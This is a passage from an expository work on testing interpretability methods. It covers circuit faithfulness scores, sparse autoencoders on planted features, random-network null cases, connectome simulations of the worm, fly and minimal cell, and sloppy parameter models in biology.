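Their main faithfulness score compares the probabilities that the circuit and the full network give to each possible output. It is

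F = −(average of D(p_network ‖ p_circuit))

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Geng and colleagues calculated F on 100 prompts. On 100 other prompts, they measured how often the circuit's answer was the same as the network's. (For one task they counted valid answers instead.) They call a pair of equally large circuits misranked if the circuit that does worse on the new prompts has the higher faithfulness score.

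They first swapped some components of known circuits for others, without using a search program. When they replaced outside signals with signals from other prompts, F misranked between 0.7 and 16.3 per cent of the pairs of altered circuits, depending on the task. F often misranked far more pairs when they used zeros instead. In one InterpBench network, F misranked the planted circuit and an altered one in 72 per cent of comparisons. The higher-scoring circuit agreed with the network less often, by 61 percentage points on average.

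The researchers then ran four search methods 30 times on each task and compared the circuits each method found. The table gives the results with signals from other prompts. The language models are ordinary trained models, tested on four tasks that people had already studied.

| Search method | Pairs misranked in language models | Average loss from choosing the higher score | Pairs misranked in planted networks |
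|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 7.2% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 2.5% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 8.4% |
| Subnetwork probing on connections | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 16.2% |

The misranking rate in language models ranged from 13.2 to 24.4 per cent, and two other faithfulness scores did about as badly, but the average loss was only a point or two. The large losses came mostly from replacing activations outside the circuit with zeros. Some disagreement is unavoidable, because a small change in probabilities can flip an answer when two answers are nearly tied, while a larger change elsewhere may not. Here, the better circuit is the one that reproduces more answers when the activations outside it come from other prompts, and it may not be closer to the true mechanism.

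Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion, in which replacing the signals a circuit's parts receive from outside the circuit can change how those parts behave. Suppose a network's main route multiplies a signal a by a signal g, which is 1 on every prompt, and a backup route adds 0.3a, for a total of 1.3a. A circuit with the main route but not the source of g still produces a when we replace g with its average. If we replace g with zero, that circuit produces nothing, and a circuit with only the backup route scores higher even though it supplies less than a quarter of the total.

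To test this explanation, they selected 100 pairs in which the ranking was wrong on both sets of prompts and the loss was at least half a percentage point. For each pair, they restored the network's original signals on some of the connections outside the circuits. They tried up to 50 choices of connections and checked any success on the second set of prompts. In 96 of the 100 pairs, some choice reversed the ranking without any change to the circuits. In 60 pairs, restoring the signals on about 5 per cent of the groups of connections was enough.

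This is good evidence that the replaced signals contributed to those errors. It is weaker evidence about misranked pairs in general, since the researchers chose persistent cases, and 50 attempts give an unstable ranking many chances to flip. It would also help to know how often the same search can turn a correct ranking into a wrong one.

### Planting features

Sparse autoencoders need a different test, because each InterpBench network performs one small task and has too few features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activity without a network. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features. Each sample was a weighted sum of the active features, about 20 on average. They set the autoencoders' dictionary size and expected number of active features to match the data.

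They marked the results in two ways. Explained variance measures how well the autoencoder reproduces the activity:

explained variance = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of the activity from its mean)

Explained variance measures how closely the autoencoder's output matches its input. It is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 if the output is always the mean. Recovery measures whether the autoencoder found the planted features. For each planted feature, Korznikov and colleagues took the closest direction in the dictionary and calculated the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

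An autoencoder can score well on explained variance while recovering the planted features poorly. Suppose the planted features are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a sample contains two units of the first and one of the second. The sample is (3, 1), which also equals three units of (1, 0) plus one unit of (0, 1). Both descriptions are exact and use two directions, but (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine of 0.71 with the nearest planted feature. The limit on active directions should expose the mistake, because when (1, 1) occurs alone, the wrong dictionary needs two directions to describe it instead of one. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether it does so in practice.

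In the simpler setting, every feature was equally common. Three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of these three found three of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of active directions for every sample, recovered 99.9 per cent of the features.

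In the more realistic setting, the most common features were active in about 6 per cent of samples and the rarest in about three in a million. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others only 7 to 9 per cent. Explained variance therefore couldn't be used to tell which type had recovered the most features. As expected, the autoencoders found mainly the common features. The most common 9 per cent of features account for nearly 60 per cent of all the activity in this setting, so learning the rare ones does little to reduce the total error, which is what training aims to do. But a safety researcher may be looking for a rare feature.

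Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, planted 16,384 features that depend on one another as real concepts do. For example, "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is. They treated each learned feature as a detector for the planted feature it matched best, and gave it an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is again the share of positive results that are correct, and recall is the share of the feature's appearances that the detector catches. The best type of autoencoder averaged an F1 of about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974, so the information was present.

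Much of the difference between the score of 0.88 and the 7 to 9 per cent comes from how the tests were marked. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso averaged over the features that the autoencoder had learned, so a planted feature that it missed altogether didn't lower the score. They also deliberately used dictionaries with only 4,096 directions, because they think real networks have more features than any dictionary has directions. Their rarest features were also much more common than the rarest in the other test.

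Again, the autoencoders that reproduced the activity best didn't have the best features. One type, Matching Pursuit, chooses its directions one at a time to reduce the remaining error. When the researchers increased the overlap between the planted features, this type explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well.

Nobody can calculate how well an autoencoder recovers the true features of a real network, so researchers use indirect benchmarks to compare autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested some of these benchmarks on planted features. One benchmark trains a classifier on biased examples, such as a set in which every doctor is male, then removes the learned features most closely linked to the unwanted attribute and measures how much of the bias disappears. When Chanin tested a perfect autoencoder that contained the true features,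 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders scored higher. Scores on another benchmark fell as the autoencoders trained for longer.

Sparse probing, a benchmark that measures how well a classifier can detect a concept from only a few learned features, did much better. Its scores rose fairly consistently with the true quality of the dictionary. It was less useful for comparing good autoencoders, because nearly all scored above 99 per cent on its simplest tasks at the standard setting.

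### Random networks and random parts

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after the salmon in the brain scanner, describes a null case, a version of the language model BERT with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and trained a simple classifier, or probe, to tell from the network's activity whether a review was positive. The probe did better than chance because even a random network turns different words into different numbers, so "terrible" and "wonderful" remain distinguishable. A successful probe therefore shows only that the information is present, not that training taught the network anything about opinions. The paper also cites studies in which autoencoders and circuit searches produced plausible explanations of random networks.

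Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They trained ordinary autoencoders on the activity of two language models, along with versions in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. The version that performed most like the ordinary one let each dictionary direction move only as far as a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction. It scored 0.79 on explained variance against 0.85 for the ordinary version, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing facts. Using short descriptions of its features, an AI system could predict when they would be active nearly as well as it could for the ordinary version's features.

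This version is less random than it may seem, because the limit leaves a lot of room for learning. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the starting one, whereas two random directions in the smaller model's activity typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

Sparse autoencoders with a completely frozen part are a cleaner null case, and they did worse on some tests. Their explained variance was only about 0.6. With the dictionary frozen, one type scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on editing facts, while the ordinary version scored about 0.73. But both versions scored 0.70 on sparse probing at one setting. Among tens of thousands of random directions, a few are likely to match any given concept by chance. So sparse probing may rank trained autoencoders reasonably well, as Chanin found, without showing that any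 of them has learned the network's features. Korznikov and colleagues write that they are criticising the benchmarks, not sparse autoencoders as such.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure errors. They would report how much the result varies with the data and the random seed, and run the same method on suitable null cases. Running it on a fully random network tests whether the result depends on training at all, and running it on a network with one random block tests whether the result depends on what that block learned.

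This would prevent many false discoveries, and a randomised network is easy to make. But a careful estimate is of limited use if several incompatible explanations fit the network equally well.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Two attention heads may each be able to do the same job alone, as the two sides of the mouse's motor cortex can. A circuit that includes either head without the other then reproduces the behaviour, so testing whether a circuit is sufficient cannot distinguish between the two circuits.

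Results from Geng and colleagues suggest this is common even in planted networks. On nine of their ten InterpBench tasks, 30 runs of EAP-IG produced 30 different circuits of the same size. On every task, the EAP-IG circuits matched the network's answers at least 99.7 per cent of the time on average. The planted circuits matched them between 97.3 and 100 per cent of the time, and on nine tasks they matched slightly less often than the EAP-IG circuits. Matching the network's answers therefore can't identify the planted circuit. Many of the differences between circuits may be trivial, though, because some of their connections probably carry nothing important.

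Whether two circuits count as the same also depends on how people compare them. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short logic proofs. They compared an ordinary network with one in which three-quarters of the weights had to be zero. The two networks' lists of the ten most important attention heads overlapped a lot, but many heads had equal scores and the program always broke ties the same way. When they broke ties at random, the overlap fell sharply. Overlap between groups of connections was low, and sometimes close to chance.

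Researchers can narrow the choice by allowing only simpler explanations or by requiring an explanation to predict more, such as the effect of ablating a particular pair of heads. If each of two heads is sufficient, the behaviour will survive the loss of either one but not both. A circuit that includes only one of them fails this test, while the statement that either head is enough passes it and is still compact. As with the chip's transistors, though, there are soon too many combinations to test.

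### Planted and natural systems

Defenders of interpretability methods can argue that planted systems are unlike the networks people want to understand. An InterpBench network performs only one task, while a language model performs a huge number. The artificial features are straight directions by design, but some concepts in real networks may not be. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also warn of "unknown unknowns", properties of real networks that nobody has thought to include.

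They reply that an autoencoder that fails when its assumptions are true by design is unlikely to work on a real network. Korznikov and colleagues similarly expect more realistic data to make the task harder, but three of their four types of autoencoder did slightly better in the realistic setting than in the simple one. Random directions packed tightly together may be harder to find than the features of a real network, which could be arranged in some helpful way. The planted data do reproduce some patterns from real networks. In both, Matryoshka autoencoders tend to learn good features but reconstruct the activity rather poorly.

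Some methods also pass these tests. TopK found nearly every planted feature when all were equally common, and ACDC and EAP-IG were good at picking out planted connections. These results show that the methods can work under suitable conditions, but not that those conditions hold in a language model. Geng and colleagues found misranking about twice as often in circuits from ordinary language models as in circuits from planted networks.

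The agents' results didn't carry over reliably either. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the best descriptions of planted components, narrowly ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Khan and colleagues tried both on a ten-component circuit from an ordinary language model, human judges rated eight of Claude's descriptions correct and one of Gemini's. Gemini had often described a component as causing the answer because its activity was related to the answer.

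## Complete maps of small organisms: worm, fly and minimal cell

Biologists have complete or nearly complete parts lists for a few small organisms, though no organism has a known answer like the one planted in an InterpBench network. They have mapped every neuron in a roundworm and in the brain of a fruit fly, and they have built a bacterium with hardly more genes than it needs to live. Jonas and Kording needed little more than a list of transistors and wires to make a simulated chip run Donkey Kong. The equivalent list for an animal or a cell leaves out much of what a simulation needs, and researchers have had to supply the rest by experiment, training or guesswork.

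### The worm's wiring

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and two colleagues published a map of its nervous system, which they traced from electron-microscope images of very thin slices. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a substance that acts on another, and 600 gap junctions, where current flows directly between two neurons.

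The map helped explain some of the worm's reflexes. A worm backs away from a touch on the head and moves forward after a touch on the tail. Martin Chalfie and colleagues used the wiring data, before the full map came out, to choose which neurons to kill with a laser. They then worked out what those neurons did from the responses that disappeared. In their short account, touch-sensitive neurons at the front excite the neurons that drive backward movement and probably inhibit those that drive forward movement, while touch-sensitive neurons at the rear do the reverse.

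That reflex involves few neurons. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested how well the wiring predicts activity across the whole head. They engineered worms whose neurons fire in response to a pulse of light and glow when active. They held each worm still, activated one neuron every 30 seconds and recorded the others. With 113 worms they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6 per cent, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

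Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to respond to each other than neurons further apart in the network. But many directly connected pairs reliably showed no response, and some neurons responded strongly to others that had hardly any path to them.

A signal can also take indirect routes, so a fair comparison has to include every path. Randi and colleagues simulated the network, using the number of synapses as the strength of each connection and gene activity to guess whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. They scored the predictions by explained variance, a measure also used for sparse autoencoders. The simulation scored below 0, so guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate.

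### Why the worm's responses differ from its wiring

Part of the problem is that the map does not give a connection's strength or reliably show its sign (whether it excites or inhibits). The neuron AFD, for example, has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY but excites it, because AFD also releases a peptide, a short chain of amino acids. Randi and colleagues used a program to find the strengths and signs that best fitted their measurements, without adding any connections. The predictions improved but were still poor.

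Neurons can also communicate by releasing peptides and other substances that drift through the surrounding fluid and affect any neuron with the right receptor, even one with no synapse from the sender. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that have trouble releasing these substances. The wiring predicted the mutants' responses somewhat better than those of normal worms.

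The neuron RID shows the effect clearly. It has only a few weak outgoing connections, and the simulation predicted that three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB, would not respond to it. In ordinary worms all three responded strongly, but in the mutants the responses were weaker or absent. All three types have receptors for peptides that RID makes. In 53 pairs of neurons, one neuron responded to the other in ordinary worms but reliably failed to do so in the mutants, so these pairs may communicate only through peptides.

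Drifting substances can't fully explain the poor agreement, since agreement was poor in the mutants too. The response of one neuron to another also varied from trial to trial, sometimes changing from excitation to inhibition, perhaps because of what the worm had been doing before. The experiment is also limited because the engineered worms are sluggish, and activating one neuron at a time can't show what happens when two signals arrive together. Some of the simulation's assumptions about timing may be wrong, but they don't affect the finding that some pairs of neurons have a synapse and no response.

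Randi and colleagues also tried to predict which neurons would be active together without stimulation. The responses they had measured predicted this better than the wiring did, but those responses fill a table with thousands of entries, so they are not a compact description.

Wireless signals may matter less in larger animals, because the molecules that carry them take longer to drift across a larger brain. But mammals also have peptides and receptors of this kind, including in the cortex.

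### A model of the fly's brain

In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues turned a slightly earlier version, with 127,400 neurons, into a simulation in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024). Another program had predicted from images of the brain which substance each neuron releases, and so whether it excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to.

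The simulation treats all neurons alike. Each has a voltage v, in millivolts, which leaks back towards a resting level of −52, and an input g, which fades within a few milliseconds:

20 × dv/dt = g − (v + 52)

5 × dg/dt = −g

Time is in milliseconds. A neuron fires and resets when its voltage reaches −45. Each of its synapses then adds 0.275 to the receiving neuron's g, or subtracts 0.275 if the synapse is inhibitory. Under these equations, a resting neuron fires if about 160 excitatory synapses act on it at once. Shiu and colleagues took the other constants from earlier work, so 0.275 was the only number they could adjust.

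The researchers mainly studied feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the tube's largest segment. When the researchers activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons at 100 impulses a second, MN9 fired in every run. After they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one run out of 100. So the result depends on the fly's actual wiring, although shuffling disrupts too much at once to show which aspects matter.

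In the simulation, even the strongest sugar signal activated only 455 of the 127,400 neurons. Of these, 47 could make MN9 fire by themselves, and 14 of the 47 also weakened MN9's response to sugar when silenced.

Shiu and colleagues then activated 106 types of neuron, one at a time, in living flies and compared the results with the simulation.

| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
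| Simulation predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Simulation predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The simulation was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. Always predicting "no extension" would have been right for about 87 per cent, because most types have no effect. The simulation predicted that 11 types would make the flies extend the proboscis, and ten did. This is better evidence, because only 14 of all 106 types do. Across all 164 predictions that the researchers tested, 91 per cent were correct, or 84 per cent if this experiment is excluded.

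Some of the correct predictions were new. Biologists had thought that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to weak salt. The simulation predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding unless the sugar signal was strong. When Shiu and colleagues activated them in real flies, the flies responded less to weak sugar but still responded to strong sugar.

The simulation's failures are just as useful. Activating a neuron called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but this doesn't happen in the simulation. Phantom inhibits Scapula, which inhibits Roundup, which helps to activate MN9. In a real fly, Scapula is probably active much of the time, so silencing it would release Roundup from inhibition. In the simulation, every neuron is silent until something activates it, so inhibiting Scapula changes nothing. The simulation was also wrong about Usnea, which seems to depend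 on peptides, much like RID in the worm.

### Giving the simulated brain a body

Eon Systems, the company where Shiu now works, has connected the brain simulation to a simulated body. In an account reprinted in Human Progress' *the first multi behavior brain upload*, the company says the original model predicted motor behaviour with 95 per cent accuracy. That figure matches the result for the 106 types of neuron, which covered one movement of the proboscis and had a baseline of 87 per cent.

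The word "upload" overstates what this simulation includes. It leaves out the fly's internal state, so it can't represent hunger, which affects whether a real fly extends its proboscis. FlyWire's map also stops at the neck, so it omits the nerve cord that controls the legs. Researchers therefore have to choose how activity in the brain's output neurons moves the simulated legs, and a realistic walk may depend more on that choice than on the brain's wiring. A stricter test would be to silence a neuron in the simulation, predict how the walk will change, and then silence the same neuron in a real fly.

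### Training the numbers that the map leaves out

Shiu and colleagues gave every synapse the same strength. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, found the strengths by training. They modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, which has 64 types of neuron. The simulation has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections, but neurons of the same type share the same settings, so training had to set only 734 numbers. The researchers trained the network to estimate motion in clips from an animated film, using no recordings from neurons.

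Researchers trained 50 networks from different starting points and compared the ten that did the task best with the results of 26 earlier studies. Biologists already knew whether each of 32 neuron types responds more to brightening or dimming light. The networks' median prediction was right for all 32, and the best single network was right for 30. The networks also correctly predicted that T4 neurons respond to moving bright edges and T5 neurons to moving dark ones.

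Good predictions required both the wiring and the training. With the correct wiring and random settings, the networks still predicted the neurons' preferences for brighter or dimmer light, but they did badly on the direction of motion. Trained networks built only from which types of neuron connect, without the detailed wiring between individual cells, predicted activity poorly.

Even with both, some of the 50 networks ended up with the wrong mechanism. One subtype of T4 neuron responds to upward motion in real flies. In some networks it preferred downward motion, and in others it had no preference. The networks with the correct preference had the lowest average task error, but only slightly, at 5.30 compared with 5.32 for those with the opposite preference. In the networks where it preferred downward motion, two types of neuron that provide input to T4 had swapped roles, so the one that should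 respond to brightening responded to dimming and vice versa. Measuring the T4 neuron in a fly is enough to rule out these networks and establish what the two input types do.

Lappalainen and colleagues tested the method on artificial networks, where the true activity of each unit is known. They trained the networks to recognise handwritten digits, then tried to predict the units' activity from the wiring and the task alone. The median correlation between predicted and true activity was 0.85 when each unit had 10 per cent of the possible connections, but 0.38 when it had 80 per cent. Adding rough estimates of the connection strengths raised it above 0.9 in both cases. Brains are sparsely wired, which should make the predictions more accurate, whereas the layers of most artificial networks are densely connected. But researchers already know every weight in an artificial network, so they don't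 need to infer the strengths.

### What a few recordings add to the wiring

The same wiring can produce different activity because neurons differ in how easily they respond. Suppose two neurons inhibit each other. Each one's activity is 10 minus s times the other's, or zero if that would be negative, where s measures how easily it responds. If s is 0.5, both settle at about 6.7. If s is 2, the neuron that starts out more active settles at 10 and silences the other. The second pair acts as a switch, but its wiring diagram is the same as the first pair's. Biologists have found that the same wiring can produce different activity in a similar way in a small circuit that controls a crab's stomach.

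Recording either neuron would tell the two cases apart and also reveal what the other neuron is doing. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied whether recording a few neurons can likewise reveal the activity of the rest in larger networks. They simulated a "teacher" network and gave a "student" network the same wiring but not the settings of the individual neurons. They trained the student to match the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then checked its predictions for the others. Two of the teachers used real wiring, one from the circuit that controls a fly larva's movement and the other from the circuit behind the adult fly's sense of direction.

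The student predicted the activity of the unrecorded neurons well above chance when it had the wiring, but failed without it. The number of recordings it needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity, roughly the number of separate patterns that combine to produce it, rather than on the size of the network. If a thousand neurons all follow mixtures of three patterns, recording a few can be enough. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar could also calculate which neurons would be most useful to record.

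That is encouraging for anyone who has little more than a wiring map. But the teacher was a simulation whose neurons communicated only through the wiring, whereas the worm's neurons also communicate in other ways.

### The minimal cell

A cell's genome is the nearest thing it has to a parts list. Clyde Hutchison and colleagues (2016), in *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome*, described JCVI-syn3.0, a bacterium with 473 genes, fewer than any cell found in nature that can reproduce by itself. They didn't know what 149 of the genes did, except that for some they knew the general type. For instance, they might know that a gene makes a transporter but not what it transports.

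The researchers had first tried to design the genome mainly from what biologists already knew, but the design did not produce a living cell. They then disrupted genes at random in a related bacterium to see which ones it could lose. Many genes were unnecessary for survival but necessary for growth at a reasonable speed. In some pairs of genes, the cell could lose either one but not both. The researchers eventually built a living cell, though they could not explain almost a third of its genes.

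Jonathan Karr and colleagues had already simulated a natural bacterium, *Mycoplasma genitalium*, which has 525 genes. In *A Whole-Cell Computational Model Predicts Phenotype from Genotype* (2012), they divided the cell's activity into 28 processes, such as metabolism and the copying of DNA, and modelled each with whatever mathematics suited it. The program ran every process separately for one simulated second, updated the cell's shared stock of molecules, and repeated this until the cell divided. The researchers took more than 1,900 parameter values for the model from the literature, many of them measured in other species.

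Some of the simulated cells began copying their DNA much later than others, but they copied it faster because they had more time to stockpile its building blocks. The total time to divide therefore varied less than the separate stages did. Nobody had programmed this pattern. The researchers found this short explanation of one behaviour by examining a simulation far too large for anyone to keep in mind.

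Karr and colleagues also deleted each gene in turn in the model and predicted whether the cell would survive. They were right 79 per cent of the time. Earlier experiments had suggested that about 79 per cent of the bacterium's protein-coding genes are essential, so predicting death every time would have scored about as well, although the simulation was much better than chance at telling essential genes from non-essential ones. In a follow-up study in 2013, Jayodita Sanghvi and colleagues measured how fast real mutants grew and found that some of the simulated growth rates were wrong. They used the errors to work out which enzymes probably had the wrong reaction rates in the model, and new measurements supported the corrections.

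In *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell* (2022), Zane Thornburg and colleagues modelled JCVI-syn3A, a faster-growing version of the minimal cell with some genes restored. Their simulation used the cell's geometry, reaction rates and measured protein amounts. It produced a realistic doubling time and range of lifetimes for the RNA copies of genes. For most of the simulated time, it treated the cell as a well-stirred mixture. In *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, first posted in 2025, the same group tracked molecules through space over a whole cell cycle of about 100 minutes, including division.

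The researchers used microscope images to guide the changes in the cell's shape, so the simulation doesn't explain how the cell divides. Biologists don't fully know either. In 2021 James Pelletier and colleagues found that seven of the restored genes are necessary for normal division, and the functions of five were unclear. A simulation can include such a gene and the resources needed to make its protein, but it can't include what the protein does. Deleting the gene therefore wouldn't harm the simulated cell, even if it would kill the real one.

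### Working simulations and usable accounts

Researchers with a working simulation are in much the same position as Jonas and Kording with their chip. They can record everything and break any part, but they still have to find an explanation. The fly simulation has sometimes helped them find one. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, JO-CE through 103 synapses and JO-F through 78. Shiu and colleagues found that only JO-CE strongly activated this neuron in the simulation, and recordings from flies confirmed it. When they silenced three inhibitory neurons in the simulation, JO-F began to activate the grooming neuron too. So JO-F probably excites the grooming neuron directly while inhibiting it through the other three. This explanation is short enough to remember, and researchers can test it by silencing the same three neurons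 in a fly, which nobody had done when the paper came out.

People can also find explanations in the map itself. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, used connections in the fly's visual system to predict that six types of neuron help it see shapes by responding to the orientation of what the fly sees. Calle-Schuler, Santana-Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive mechanosensory connectome reveals a somatotopically organized neural circuit architecture*, studied how a fly aims its legs at wherever something has touched its head. They found that the circuit is arranged by position on the head, which briefly describes a great many connections.

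Explanations like these are easier to find if each behaviour depends on a small part of the brain. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) reports that small, independent groups of neurons best describe the activity in a model based on the fly brain's wiring. In the model, stimulating one group has little effect on the others, even though a short path connects almost any two neurons in the brain. This would make the brain nearly decomposable in Simon's sense, but the paper acknowledges that experiments on real flies still have to test it.

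Larger brains may be harder to explain through their neurons and connections. In *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work* (The Transmitter, October 2026), the Harvard biologist Bence Ölveczky describes his early research on how the retina processes motion and how zebra finches sing. In both cases he could follow signals from one stage to the next and explain each stage by its neurons and their connections. When he turned to the cortex, this approach stopped working for many complex behaviours, and he suggests that neuroscientists may need a new concept of understanding.

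His early successes resemble the worm's touch reflex and the fly's feeding circuit, in which signals pass through a few stages in a clear order. These successes don't show that a behaviour spread across much of the cortex can be explained in the same way. But the standard for understanding shouldn't be so loose that any accurate simulation meets it, because then a perfect copy of a brain would count as an explanation of that brain.

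Neuroscientists also disagree about foundation models, large networks trained to predict how brains respond, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026). Some doubt that these models will help anyone understand how brains work. Simulations built from wiring maps have an advantage because each simulated neuron stands for a particular real one. If a researcher uses the simulation to explain a behaviour, others can test the explanation by silencing the same neurons in the animal.

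## How many parameters matter in biology and economics

Shiu and colleagues gave every synapse in their simulated fly brain the same strength, which can't be right, but the simulation still predicted most of the feeding behaviour they tested. Perhaps a model can get many of its numbers wrong and still work because only a few of them matter. Physicists have found something like this in models of cells and many other systems. But geneticists who look for the causes of a trait such as height find thousands, nearly all with tiny effects, and some economists find that good forecasts use most of the available predictors. A short explanation of a system's behaviour may exist if the behaviour depends on a few numbers, but seems less likely if it depends on thousands.

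### Two decay rates that are hard to tell apart

A parameter is a number in a model that somebody has to set, such as the rate at which a substance decays. Suppose a sample contains equal amounts of two radioactive substances and a detector records only their combined signal:

y(t) = e^(−at) + e^(−bt)

The true decay rates, a and b, are 1.1 and 0.9 per hour. If we set both rates to 1, their sum stays the same, and the predicted curve, which starts at 2, is wrong by at most 0.006. If we set both to 1.1, the sum changes, and the curve is wrong by up to 0.074.

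To see why, call the average rate g and half the difference d, so that a = g + d and b = g − d. Then

y(t) = e^(−gt) (e^(−dt) + e^(dt)) ≈ 2e^(−gt) (1 + d²t²/2)

The difference between the rates affects the curve only through its square, which is tiny when the difference is small. The data therefore determine the sum of the rates well but hardly constrain the difference.

The Fisher information matrix measures this for any number of parameters. It is a table with one row and one column for each parameter. For a model fitted to data with random errors of size σ, the entry for parameters i and j is

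F_ij = Σ (∂y/∂θ_i)(∂y/∂θ_j) / σ²

where the sum runs over the data points and ∂y/∂θ_i is how fast the prediction changes as parameter i changes. The diagonal entries show how strongly each parameter affects the predictions. The other entries show how similar the effects of two parameters are. When two effects are similar, we can raise one parameter and lower the other with little overall change.

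The matrix's eigenvectors are combinations of parameters whose effects don't overlap, and each one's eigenvalue measures how much the predictions change when that combination changes. Researchers call a combination stiff if its eigenvalue is large and sloppy if it is very small. The data determine a stiff combination precisely because changing it changes the predictions a lot. A sloppy model's predictions depend strongly on a few combinations of parameters and hardly at all on the rest.

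Waterfall, Casey and colleagues (2006), in *The sloppy model universality class and the Vandermonde matrix*, give a formula for the matrix of a sum of decays, with changes in the rates measured as percentages. For rates of 1.1 and 0.9, the diagonal entries are 0.25 and the other two are 0.2475, apart from a constant factor. The eigenvalue for raising both rates by the same percentage is 0.25 + 0.2475 = 0.4975. The eigenvalue for raising one and lowering the other by the same percentage is 0.25 − 0.2475 = 0.0025, about 200 times smaller. The effect on the curve is proportional to the square root of the eigenvalue, so the second change has to be about 14 times as large as the first to have the same effect.

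The contrast grows quickly as more substances are added. Waterfall and colleagues found that for a mixture of twelve real substances, each eigenvalue was nearly ten times smaller than the one before, and the smallest was ten billion times smaller than the largest. They assumed the correct model and complete data, so neither a modeling mistake nor a lack of measurements explains the contrast.

Whether a model is sloppy can depend on how we choose its parameters. Suppose we fit a curve between x = 0 and x = 1 with a sum of powers, p₀ + p₁x + p₂x² and so on. The high powers have similar shapes, flat at first and then steep, so a little more of one can make up for a little less of another, which makes the model sloppy. When Waterfall and colleagues rewrote the same curves as sums of other polynomials with very different shapes, the sloppiness disappeared. As with the magic square, describing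 the problem differently solved it. This is harder to do for a cell, because genes and drugs act on particular reaction rates, not on the combinations a modeller would prefer.

### Seventeen models of cells

In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (2007), Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues examined 17 published models of processes such as the daily rhythm, metabolism and signalling between cells. The models had from about ten to more than 200 parameters, and all 17 were sloppy. In all but one, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest, so the sloppiest combination of parameters could change more than a thousand times as much as the stiffest and have the same effect.

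The eigenvalues were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no gap between the important parameter combinations and the unimportant ones. The number of combinations that matter therefore depends on how accurate the predictions must be, much as the number of useful rules for Go depends on how well one wants to play.

One of the 17 models describes how growth factors, proteins that cause cells to grow or mature, act on a type of rat cell. Kevin Brown and colleagues built it in *The statistical mechanics of complex signaling networks* (2004). They illustrate stiffness with a protein that attaches to a second protein at one rate and detaches at a different rate. If the cell responds only to the balance between attached and free proteins, the ratio of the two rates is stiff. Their product is sloppy, because doubling both rates leaves the balance unchanged.

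Brown and colleagues fitted their model's 48 parameters to 68 measurements from 14 experiments. Afterwards every parameter was still uncertain by a factor of more than 50. Yet the model made precise predictions about new experiments, and laboratory tests confirmed some of them.

Gutenkunst and colleagues then considered measuring the parameters directly instead. They took one prediction, the activity of a protein called ERK after a drug has blocked one branch of the pathway. This prediction involves 24 of the 48 parameters. To make it about as precise as the original fit did, biologists would have to measure all 24 to within 25 per cent, and even one such measurement in a living cell would be difficult. If they measured 23 that precisely but knew the last only to within a thousandfold range, the prediction would probably be useless. This is the case for about 18 of the 24 parameters when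 any one of them is the poorly known one.

So the model depends on only a few combinations of parameters, but it is sensitive to most parameters individually. The fit works because it adjusts the parameters together, so when one is too high, others change to compensate. Errors in separate measurements don't cancel in this way. This problem could affect any model of a cell built from published reaction rates, such as the one Karr and colleagues built with more than 1,900 values.

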